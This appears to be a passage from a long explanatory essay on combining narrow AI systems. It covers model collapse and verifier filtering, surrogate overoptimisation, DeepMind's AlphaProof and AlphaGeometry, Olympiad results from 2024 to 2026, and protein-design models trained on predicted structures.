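Questions that no single expert could answer were harder. One expert might know which company a person works for, and another might know where the company is based, but neither could say where the person's employer is based. A model was trained on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. It answered 34% of the questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording raised this to 37%, and having the model write out the intermediate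 fact raised it to over 60%.

None of this breaks the data processing inequality, because the experts' combined writing contained every fact the model needed. Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover discovering skills that none of the experts has. Their result only partly supports the idea that narrow systems can replace a general one. The experts supply the knowledge, but the student that combines it is more general than any of them, and in these experiments it was always a language model.

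### Model collapse, and what a verifier changes

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against training models on synthetic data. It defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each generation trains on only 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that the fact is missing from the first set is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, and each model can only reproduce what it has seen, no later generation can recover it. The outputs become less varied over time, and in the simplest mathematical case they all end up identical.

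To test this on language, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the collection by continuing each passage, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. The worst result came from discarding all the real data, which developers don't need to do.

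*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on preventing collapse. Developers can keep all the earlier data and add synthetic data to it, which stops the errors from growing without limit. They can also mix in new real data in each round. However, one study in the review found that even a small proportion of synthetic data can make a model worse.

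Yi and colleagues studied filtering, where a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example before the next round of training. They analysed a simple model that estimates an unknown quantity, and a verifier that has its own, possibly wrong, estimate of it. They proved that repeated filtering moves the model's estimate towards the verifier's, even if the verifier's is wrong.

Filtering can reduce a model's error at first and then increase it. In a simplified example, the true value is 10, the model's estimate starts at 7, and the answers the verifier accepts are centred on 11. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimate goes from 7 to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, then grows towards 1. A developer without an independent measurement would not know when to stop.

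In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers trained an image generator on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a verifier kept the 10% it rated most realistic for each digit, and the generator trained on those. The best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier in that run had learned from those same 60,000 images, so the generator was recovering information the researchers already had, as the term I(X;S|D) allows. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

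In a similar test, a small language model wrote news summaries and was trained on the 12.5% that were closest to the reference summaries. Its scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without the filter made no real progress. The reference summaries for the training articles were the external check. This works for a benchmark, where somebody has already written the answers, but a team exploring new reactor designs has no existing answers to compare against.

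*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that, for verifiers in general, filtering shifts the source of collapse to the verifier's mistakes. If rewards have a maximum size C, and ε measures how far the verifier's judgements diverge from the truth, the long-run loss is at most C√(2ε). Halving this bound therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter. The advantage over an unfiltered loop is that developers can estimate ε with a held-out set of difficult test cases.

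A good filter can improve results as well as prevent damage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked better than a full human-written dataset. There is also some evidence that an unfiltered loop need not decay. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive generations of simple networks converged on a structured dataset instead of collapsing. That analysis covers only linear networks, and a stable, structured dataset can still be false.

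### Overoptimisation

A system that searches for good designs may end up selecting ones that only look good because of another system's mistakes, which was Hobson's objection to simulated reactors. He argued that a human engineer runs a simulation to learn something, stays within conditions where it is accurate, and adjusts it when the results look wrong, whereas a neural network is trained only to get a high score. If a flaw in the simulation makes a useless design look excellent, a long search is likely to find that design. The simulation would need to cover every design the network might try, be accurate for all of them, and run fast enough for millions of trials. Hobson thought it would be hard to do all of this at once.

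For example, suppose a surrogate model scores 1,000 candidate designs. Each score is U = V + X, where V is the design's true quality and X is the surrogate's error. Let V and X be independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, so the winner's true quality averages only 2.3.

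When the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the winning score is lower, at 3.6, but the winner is better. Error accounts for 0.5²/(1² + 0.5²), or one fifth, of the score.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winning score | True quality of the winner | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

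The least accurate surrogate produces the highest winning score and the worst design. Searching more candidates is an inefficient remedy. With an error of 1, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the winner's score to 6.9 and its true quality to 3.4, a gain of only 1.1 in quality. The gap between score and true quality grows by the same amount.

These figures assume that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one design in 1,000 breaks the simulator and gains 50 points regardless of its quality. A search through 1,000 designs has a 63% chance of including at least one such design, and when it does, the winner will be little better than a design picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.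 If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the average quality of the designs that reach it falls back to the overall average. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising instead.

Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score chatbot replies, with fairly encouraging results. The scores were consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. But Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. In engineering there is a clear reason to expect a connection, because a search for exceptional designs tends to lead out of distribution, where the surrogate's errors are likely to be larger.

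One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Engineers can rank designs by μ − kσ, where μ is the predicted quality, σ is the estimated uncertainty, and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1, a design predicted at 4 ± 0.5 beats one predicted at 5 ± 2. A common way to estimate σ is to train several surrogates and measure how much their predictions differ. This estimate is too low when the surrogates have all learned the same mistake from the same data. Kwa and colleagues mention another precaution, capping the score so that no single error can dominate.

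Fresh tests are more dependable. In the example with an error of 1, if engineers build and accurately test the ten highest-scoring designs and keep the best, its true quality averages about 3, compared with 2.3 for the surrogate's top-scoring design and 3.24 for the best of all 1,000. Ten real tests therefore recover most of the quality lost to the surrogate's errors. The engineers can also retrain the surrogate on the results, which makes the same errors less likely to mislead the next search. Combining a narrow designer with a narrow surrogate can thus greatly reduce the number of tests needed, provided that engineers can run some tests and do so on the designs that the search ranks highest.

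### A field with neither tests nor a trusted simulation

The hardest fields offer no such correction. Hobson imagined an AI that proposes a new theory of fundamental physics. Even a simulation of the theory would not provide a usable score. People might need years to find a way to run one, and they might then be unable to tell whether a tangle of objects in it was a proton. If mass were not a basic quantity in the theory, they could not simply look up the tangle's mass.

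Molecular machines, a more practical case, were the subject of a long dispute on an internet forum. One participant, a nanotechnologist who ran a company trying to build diamond-like machine parts by pressing molecules into place, argued that no AI could work out how to do this by thought and simulation alone. Faster simulations had given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory, because they left out weak forces that the designs depend on. More accurate methods take time proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Chemists use these methods mainly for small molecules.

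A critic replied that protein folding is also intractable in theory, yet AI had learned to predict protein structures. The nanotechnologist said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for this task, had learned from simulation. That is wrong, since AlphaFold trained mainly on structures measured in laboratories, and the nanotechnologist later cited the public archive of these structures as the ground truth for protein folding. The correction strengthens the argument about molecular machines, because even AlphaFold depended on decades of measurement, and no comparable archive exists for diamond-like machine parts. Somebody could train a fast surrogate on the simulations that take less computation, but could not find out where it was wrong.

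Another participant asked whether 10,000 of the best engineers could solve the problem with a billion years to think and a large but fixed amount of computation, but no useful experiments. This participant put the engineers' chances at perhaps 40%, and thought a similar team with the knowledge of 1900 could have designed aeroplanes and rockets. The nanotechnologist compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, where thinking longer doesn't help. The nanotechnologist also thought the aeroplane example relied on hindsight, because people already know that aeroplanes can be built.

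The comparison with hidden fingers goes too far. Nothing the engineers know bears on the number of fingers, so I(X;D) is zero in the notation used above. Physicists, by contrast, know the equations that govern chemical reactions. The main obstacle is the computation needed to solve them. Epiplexity describes this kind of limit, and a better algorithm could reduce the computation needed. The critic was therefore right that the limits of present methods do not prove the task impossible.

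Every method that is practical to compute leaves something out, and chemists normally rely on experiments to learn which omissions are safe. A nanotechnologist pointed out that many different approximations might fit the published results about equally well, and that some of those results are themselves unreliable. One learned model, trained on simulations of crystals, also worked well for liquids and gases. Researchers could tell because they had evidence about liquids and gases to compare it with.

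By the end, the nanotechnologist accepted that AI might find useful approximations, and denied only that it could do so in one attempt without new experiments. The critic still thought nobody had shown that existing evidence was insufficient. As the nanotechnologist had mentioned at the start, designers might partly avoid the problem by choosing parts so large, rigid and slow-moving that simulations that need less computation describe them well, much as Hobson's engineer stays where the simulation is accurate. This would help with how the finished parts move, but not with the chemical reactions needed to make them, which somebody would still have to test in a laboratory.

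## Mathematics: specialist provers, then a general model

A designer of molecular machines has to wait for laboratory results, but a computer can check a mathematical proof completely without any experiment if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. A Lean user states a theorem in precise notation and enters commands called tactics, each of which advances the proof by one step. Lean's core program, the kernel, is an unusually quick and exact external check because it accepts the finished proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

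The main public test of AI in mathematics has been the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 problems with a combination of specialist systems and the 2025 problems with a general language model, which scored higher. The two attempts differed in much more than generality, so the higher score alone does not show that the general model had made the combination unnecessary.

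### How AlphaProof learned

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. Its central neural network takes as input what is known so far in a proof and what remains to be shown, then suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that cause errors and continues from the most promising results, much as AlphaZero explores moves in chess.

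Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the network learns to favor short proofs. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. Suppose one split leaves parts that need seven tactics and one, while another leaves two parts that need four each. Both take eight tactics in total, but the first scores −7 and the second −4. The network therefore learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

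The researchers first trained the network on computer code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then needed many problems to practise on, because each theorem is a new starting point, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so the researchers adapted Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model at the time, to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including many different translations of the same problem.

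AlphaProof also helped train its own translator. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The language model produced its own versions of problems that already had a correct translation, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. The successful attempts became new training examples for the translator. Even so, shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems when given one attempt at each. The rate was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

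A wrong translation can still be useful practice. Suppose the original problem says that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translator leaves out "greater than 2". The resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2. Lean can verify this disproof as strictly as any proof. For this reason, AlphaProof tried to disprove statements in half of its practice attempts. A wrong simulation of a reactor has no such use, because a designer who practised on it would learn to build reactors for conditions that do not exist.

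Many of the wrong translations were easy to prove or disprove, so a scheduling program limited the time spent on them. It stopped assigning a statement once AlphaProof had disproved it, and rarely returned to one that AlphaProof could prove every time. It favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts.

Only proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted went into the training data, so the network could learn from its own output without copying its mistakes. As with AlphaZero's games, practice worked out what the rules implied without adding new facts. It used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), or 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and producing the translations took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

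### Training a specialist for one problem

AlphaProof has another method for problems that a long search fails to solve. Gemini writes variations on the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes variations on some of these, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof practises on them and on the original problem, and becomes a specialist in that problem. This is a small working version of Drexler's service for developing services, although people had to write the training method and a set of 791 example variations.

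Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry, which experts had translated into Lean. The table shows the share it solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The last two rows include the extra training.

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
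| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first, yet it still failed on about four in five combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also the translator's weakest subject, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems of this kind to practise on. If so, the translator's weakness limited the prover, even with a perfect check on every proof.

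### What a proof checker can miss

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement means what its author intended. A mismatch matters little in practice sessions, but in a contest a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no points. Hubert and colleagues had to correct such errors in a public collection of test problems. Some statements were false, and others contained contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything.

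A long search can also exploit flaws in the checking software, as Hobson feared it would with simulated reactors. AlphaProof's practice environment used extra axioms for convenience, for instance to set aside one part of a proof while the program worked on another. A finished proof that relied on one of these would be invalid. The researchers therefore ran every finished proof through standard Lean and confirmed that it used only the three axioms Lean normally allows.

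### AlphaGeometry

Lean's public library lacked many of the concepts needed to state Olympiad geometry problems, so DeepMind used a separate system for them. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry to a diagram and works out what follows. It cannot add anything to the diagram, though many proofs depend on an extra point or line. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, one can join the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. When the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes such an addition, and the engine tries again.

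Few human proofs existed in a form a computer could check, so the researchers generated millions of theorems and proofs. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine derives facts about it. The program traces each fact back to the parts of the diagram that its proof needs. If the proof uses a point that is not needed to state the theorem, that point becomes an example of a useful addition to a diagram. The language model learned only from this synthetic data.

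AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 recent Olympiad-level problems, but later work raised doubts about how much its language model had contributed. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues solved 21 of the same problems with purely symbolic methods, including an older algebraic technique called Wu's method. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought its total to 27. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added points to the diagram at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and one that chose points by simple rules of thumb solved 28. These results suggest that most of AlphaGeometry's success on this test came from its symbolic engine, but they do not prove that the language model was useless, since the speed of the engine and the number of attempts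 also matter.

The same paper reports that AlphaGeometry may have produced some incorrect proofs because of programming mistakes. An Olympiad gold medallist therefore checked the new program's proofs by hand. A bug in a symbolic engine can make its proofs incorrect and could also introduce errors into the synthetic training data.

DeepMind improved both components for AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes an engine about 100 times faster and a language model trained on roughly ten times as much synthetic data. The new model used Gemini's architecture, but DeepMind trained it from scratch, so it was still a specialist. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems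 of the previous 25 years, up from 54%. DeepMind had also extended the formal language to cover 88% of the problems, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore solved about 95% of the problems its language could express. To solve many more, it would need people to design a more expressive language.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two prominent mathematicians marked the solutions, which scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

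Experts still had to translate the five non-geometry problems into Lean, and they did not finish translating one of the combinatorics problems within the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve. A team without experts could have used those translations, but would have had no independent confirmation that they were right.

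A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's general model reasons at greater length. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official wording of the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

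| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Gold medal threshold | 29 | 35 |
| Time | 19 seconds to 3 days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Form of the problems | Formal translations by experts | Official wording |
| Marking | Two mathematicians, after Lean had checked AlphaProof's proofs | Olympiad coordinators |

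The organisers confirmed that Deep Think's solutions were complete and correct, but did not examine the system or how DeepMind had run it. OpenAI also claimed 35 points in 2025 with a general-purpose model. GDN Online reported that OpenAI had not officially entered and that three former medallists had marked its solutions.

### Did the general model make the combination unnecessary?

In the contest itself, the general model largely replaced the specialist systems. DeepMind no longer needed experts to translate the problems or a separate system for geometry. But the two scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from generality, because the problems were different and the general model benefited from another year of progress.

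The difference in time is also hard to interpret, because Deep Think follows many lines of reasoning in parallel, and more chips can do more work in the same 4.5 hours. Luong and Lockhart do not say how much computing power it used. The fairest comparison would be between two systems from the same year on the same problems. Google DeepMind tried a natural-language system built on Gemini on the 2024 problems, but said only that the results "showed great promise" and gave no score.

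The 2024 combination included a general model, Gemini, which had translated the practice problems and written the variations. Gemini also proposed answers to problems that ask for all the numbers or functions with a certain property, because AlphaProof could only prove or disprove an answer it was given. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems. Searching for up to ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one of the problems it later solved and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

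Luong and Lockhart describe Deep Think's training only briefly. DeepMind used new techniques for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the training data included theorem proving and multi-step reasoning. DeepMind also gave the model a selection of high-quality solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart do not explain how DeepMind scored the model's attempts during training, or whether any of the data came from AlphaProof.

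Training a model like this usually requires some way to check its answers. Hubert and colleagues describe two common methods for natural-language mathematics. One compares the model's final answer with a known answer, so a model that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument earns the same reward as one that reasons correctly. The other uses systems that are not fully reliable to compare the model's reasoning with a reference proof. Both checks are weaker than Lean, but they are still external to the model, because they rely on an answer or proof that someone had already worked out.

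A general model may also do better as part of a combination. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) uses general models in a repeated process of checking and revision. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) similarly aims for a model that can verify its own mathematical reasoning. Self-checking can catch slips, but a model that misunderstands a theorem while writing a proof may misunderstand it again while checking.

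Natural-language proofs still need human readers. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that some mathematicians were cautious about the 2025 results because the companies had revealed little about their models and proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron language model for Olympiad problems, thanks five people for helping to mark proofs. People can mark the proofs for a contest, but not for training on AlphaProof's scale. Spending ten minutes marking one proof for each of its 80 million practice statements would take more than 6,000 working years.

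### The results of 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), claimed perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that Huawei's system Celia and Xiaohongshu's language model dots-note-3.0 each scored 42 out of 42, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI model, but Huawei announced its own result the day the article appeared.

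Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had marked its solutions and that the rules forbade human help, including choosing among several solutions the system had produced. The scores in these reports come from the companies' own announcements, whereas in 2025 the president of the Olympiad publicly confirmed DeepMind's score.

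Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, had scored 42 in a test he ran himself. But Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) pointed out that AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude, not the Olympiad's organisers, had marked the solutions. Anthropic's entry may therefore have shared blind spots with its markers.

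These scores are strong evidence that Olympiad problems no longer require a specialist prover, but they do not show that a single general model solved them unaided. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that advanced systems may run several searches and check the results before giving a final proof. Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough detail for outsiders to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts. A system publicly known as one model could contain a generator, a checker and a program that chooses between their results.

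A language model can also write its proofs in Lean, which would remove the need to trust a human or AI marker. Early attempts were much weaker than AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues compared it with Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, two language models from 2025 that mix ordinary explanations with Lean code. On a set of problems from the Putnam competition for university students, these solved 1.6% and 5.3%, while AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes on one chip. Both models are older than the systems of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what general models can now do in Lean. A general model that writes in Lean would replace AlphaProof's specialist network but would still depend on the kernel to check its proofs. Somebody would also have to confirm that the formal statement matched the original question.

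## Protein design: models trained on the predictions of other models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Protein designers look for a new sequence that will fold into a useful shape, such as one that sticks to part of a virus. They have no equivalent of Lean, because only a laboratory test can show whether a new protein works. Such a test takes far longer than checking a proof but far less time than building a fusion reactor.

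Protein designers use models to decide which proteins are worth making. Almost all of these models are narrow systems, and many were trained on the output of other models, so protein design is a good test of what combining narrow systems can do without a general one.

### From measured structures to predicted ones

Measuring the structure of one protein can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 13 protein structures in 1976 and 24,803 in 2004. According to wwPDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*, the archive reached 250,441 entries in March 2026. Some entries describe DNA or RNA, and many proteins appear more than once, so the number of different proteins is smaller.

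DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 different proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, mostly from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

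In a blind test in 2020, organisers compared predicted protein structures with newly measured, unpublished ones. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, and these scores matched its actual accuracy fairly well.

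AlphaFold learned partly from its own predictions. Its developers used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the predictions with high confidence scores. They then trained a new version from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures. During training, they often gave the new version only part of a protein, or fewer related sequences, so that it could not easily reproduce the first version's predictions. The new version was considerably more accurate.

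This improvement is consistent with the data processing inequality because the training data included real measurements, the 350,000 sequences. These contained information about how proteins evolve, and adding predicted structures put that information into a form that the new version could learn from.

Predicted structures now greatly outnumber measured ones. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 predicted structures in version 6, or about 960 for every entry in the PDB. Another large collection comes from ESMFold, which replaces the search for related sequences with a language model trained on protein sequences. The two collections together hold more than 800 million structures.

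The AlphaFold Database has also begun to include complexes, in which several chains fit together. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* gives the example of a slime mould protein that looked disordered when AlphaFold predicted a single chain. When it predicted two copies together, they wrapped around each other and formed a stable shape.

Developers of later models have used these predictions in different proportions. *Boltz-1*, an open model that predicts the structures of complexes, learned equally from measured structures and about 270,000 predicted ones for most of its training, then only from measured structures in the final stage (*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*). Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) relied much more heavily on predictions in *SimpleFold*, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a design model on predicted structures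 alone in *SimpleDesign*.

| Model | Task | Measured structures | Predicted structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predict structures | The PDB, then covering about 100,000 different proteins | High-confidence results from about 350,000 sequences |
| Boltz-1 | Predict complexes | The PDB, used alone in the final stage | About 270,000 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | Predict structures | About 160,000 | About 9 million |
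| SimpleDesign | Design new proteins | None | About 2.2 million |

Wang and colleagues tested how much the predictions helped. They trained a medium-sized version of SimpleFold on measured structures alone, then on three progressively larger mixtures of measured and predicted structures, the largest including 8.6 million predictions. Accuracy tended to rise with the amount of data. But even their largest model was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On 70 proteins from the 2020 blind test, its average score for overall shape was 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. On an easier set, the scores were 0.84 and 0.86.

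The training data may explain little of the remaining gap. SimpleFold does not search for related sequences, and it uses a general-purpose network design instead of AlphaFold's specialised one. SimpleFold is still a narrow system in the sense used here, because Wang and colleagues trained it only to predict protein structures.

### From a shape to a protein

A typical design process reverses the order of structure prediction. It starts with a model such as RFdiffusion, which turns random positions into a plausible protein backbone over many small steps. The backbone has a shape but no sequence, so a second model, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences that should fold into it.

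A structure predictor such as ESMFold or AlphaFold then predicts how each proposed sequence will fold, without being given the intended backbone. A sequence passes if its predicted shape is within 2 Å of the intended shape. Designers call a shape designable if at least one of its proposed sequences passes. They order DNA for some of the sequences that pass, have cells produce the proteins, and measure whether the proteins fold and work as intended.

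Lu and colleagues used RFdiffusion to generate shapes of 100 to 500 amino acids and ProteinMPNN to propose sequences for them. With one sequence per shape, 49% of the shapes passed, and with eight, 72% did. If each sequence had an independent 49% chance of passing, more than 99% of shapes would pass within eight attempts. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain shapes, and more sequences from the same model would help little with those shapes.

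The filter matters because a laboratory can test only a small fraction of the candidates. Suppose a team generates 10,000 candidates, of which 100 would bind to the target. The filter passes half of those 100 and one in 20 of the rest. That leaves 545 candidates, of which 50, or 9%, would bind. A team that can run 100 laboratory tests would find about nine proteins that bind, compared with about one if it had picked at random from the original 10,000.

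Now suppose that the design models share some of the filter's mistakes, so that one in five bad candidates passes. The same 50 good candidates are now among 2,030, and 100 tests would find two or three. Almost four times as many candidates pass, which might be mistaken for progress before the tests are run. The risk is realistic, because RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and the structure predictors all learned largely from the same archive. If the team keeps adjusting its designs to pass the filter, this is also overoptimisation.

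ProteinMPNN's sequences have done well in laboratory experiments, as Reidenbach, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity in Fully Atomistic De Novo Protein Design*. People still choose the target, decide where the new protein should attach to it and set the filter's threshold, though language models can take over some of the coordination.

Some newer models generate a protein's sequence and shape together. Researchers call the result co-designable if a structure predictor, given the generated sequence, predicts the generated shape. At SimpleDesign's most cautious setting, 53% of its proteins were co-designable, compared with 77% for La-Proteína, a more specialised model. SimpleDesign's co-designable proteins were also very similar to structures already in the PDB.

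SimpleDesign improved with further training on a smaller set of better data. Lu and colleagues first trained it on 1.8 million predicted structures, selected from more than 800 million by keeping one confident prediction from each group of similar proteins. After this, 28% of the proteins it generated were co-designable. Further training on about 440,000 predictions for proteins from a carefully curated sequence database raised this to 53%, but the successful proteins became less varied.

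### Why a stricter filter did not help

Reidenbach and colleagues traced a weakness in design models to the predicted structures they were trained on. A common training set pairs about 600,000 natural sequences with the structures that AlphaFold predicted for them. When the researchers ran the sequences through ESMFold, only 19.1% of the resulting structures matched AlphaFold's to within 2 Å across all atoms. ColabFold, a faster way of running AlphaFold 2, did best on a random sample but reproduced only about 65% of the structures.

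According to other predictors, then, many of the sequences in the training set do not fold into the shapes attached to them. A model that learns from such pairs receives poor guidance on which sequence to write for a given shape. The researchers tried three ways to improve the data:

- They kept the natural sequences but replaced AlphaFold's structures with ESMFold's, and discarded those with low confidence scores.
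- They kept only those of the original structures that passed the usual filter, meaning that at least one of eight ProteinMPNN sequences folded back into the shape.
- They had ProteinMPNN write four new sequences for each structure, folded them with ESMFold, and kept the sequence that came closest to the original shape. They used ESMFold's structure for that sequence, provided that its confidence score was high enough.

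They trained La-Proteína and a new model, Proteína-Atomística, and had each version generate 500 proteins of up to 250 amino acids. The last column of the table shows the number of groups of distinct shapes among the co-designable proteins.

| Model | Training data | Number of pairs | Co-designable | Distinct shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteína-Atomística | Original pairs | 600,000 | 76.8% | 154 |
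| Proteína-Atomística | ESMFold's structures | 160,000 | 71.0% | 132 |
| Proteína-Atomística | Structures that pass the filter | 160,000 | 72.2% | 120 |
| Proteína-Atomística | New matched sequences | 460,000 | 81.2% | 267 |
| La-Proteína | Original pairs | 600,000 | 81.0% | 213 |
| La-Proteína | New matched sequences | 460,000 | 92.2% | 283 |

The new sequences improved La-Proteína's co-designability by 13.8% and its diversity by 32.9%, relative to the original data. Both simpler remedies made Proteína-Atomística worse, but the researchers did not try them on La-Proteína.

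The filter failed partly because it tested only shapes, while the model was trained on pairs of a shape and a sequence. A shape passed if one of ProteinMPNN's sequences folded into it, but the training set still paired that shape with its natural sequence, which might not. Many pairs could therefore be mismatched even though every shape in the filtered set was designable.

This cannot explain why ESMFold's structures also failed, since ESMFold predicted each structure directly from the sequence it was paired with. One likely reason is that the training data lost variety. Both simpler remedies discarded about three quarters of the examples, and those that remained were probably the proteins that are easiest to predict. Natural sequences may also be harder to learn from. Evolution selects a protein for its function as well as its fold, so parts of its sequence may have little to do with its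 shape, while ProteinMPNN selects every amino acid to suit the shape.

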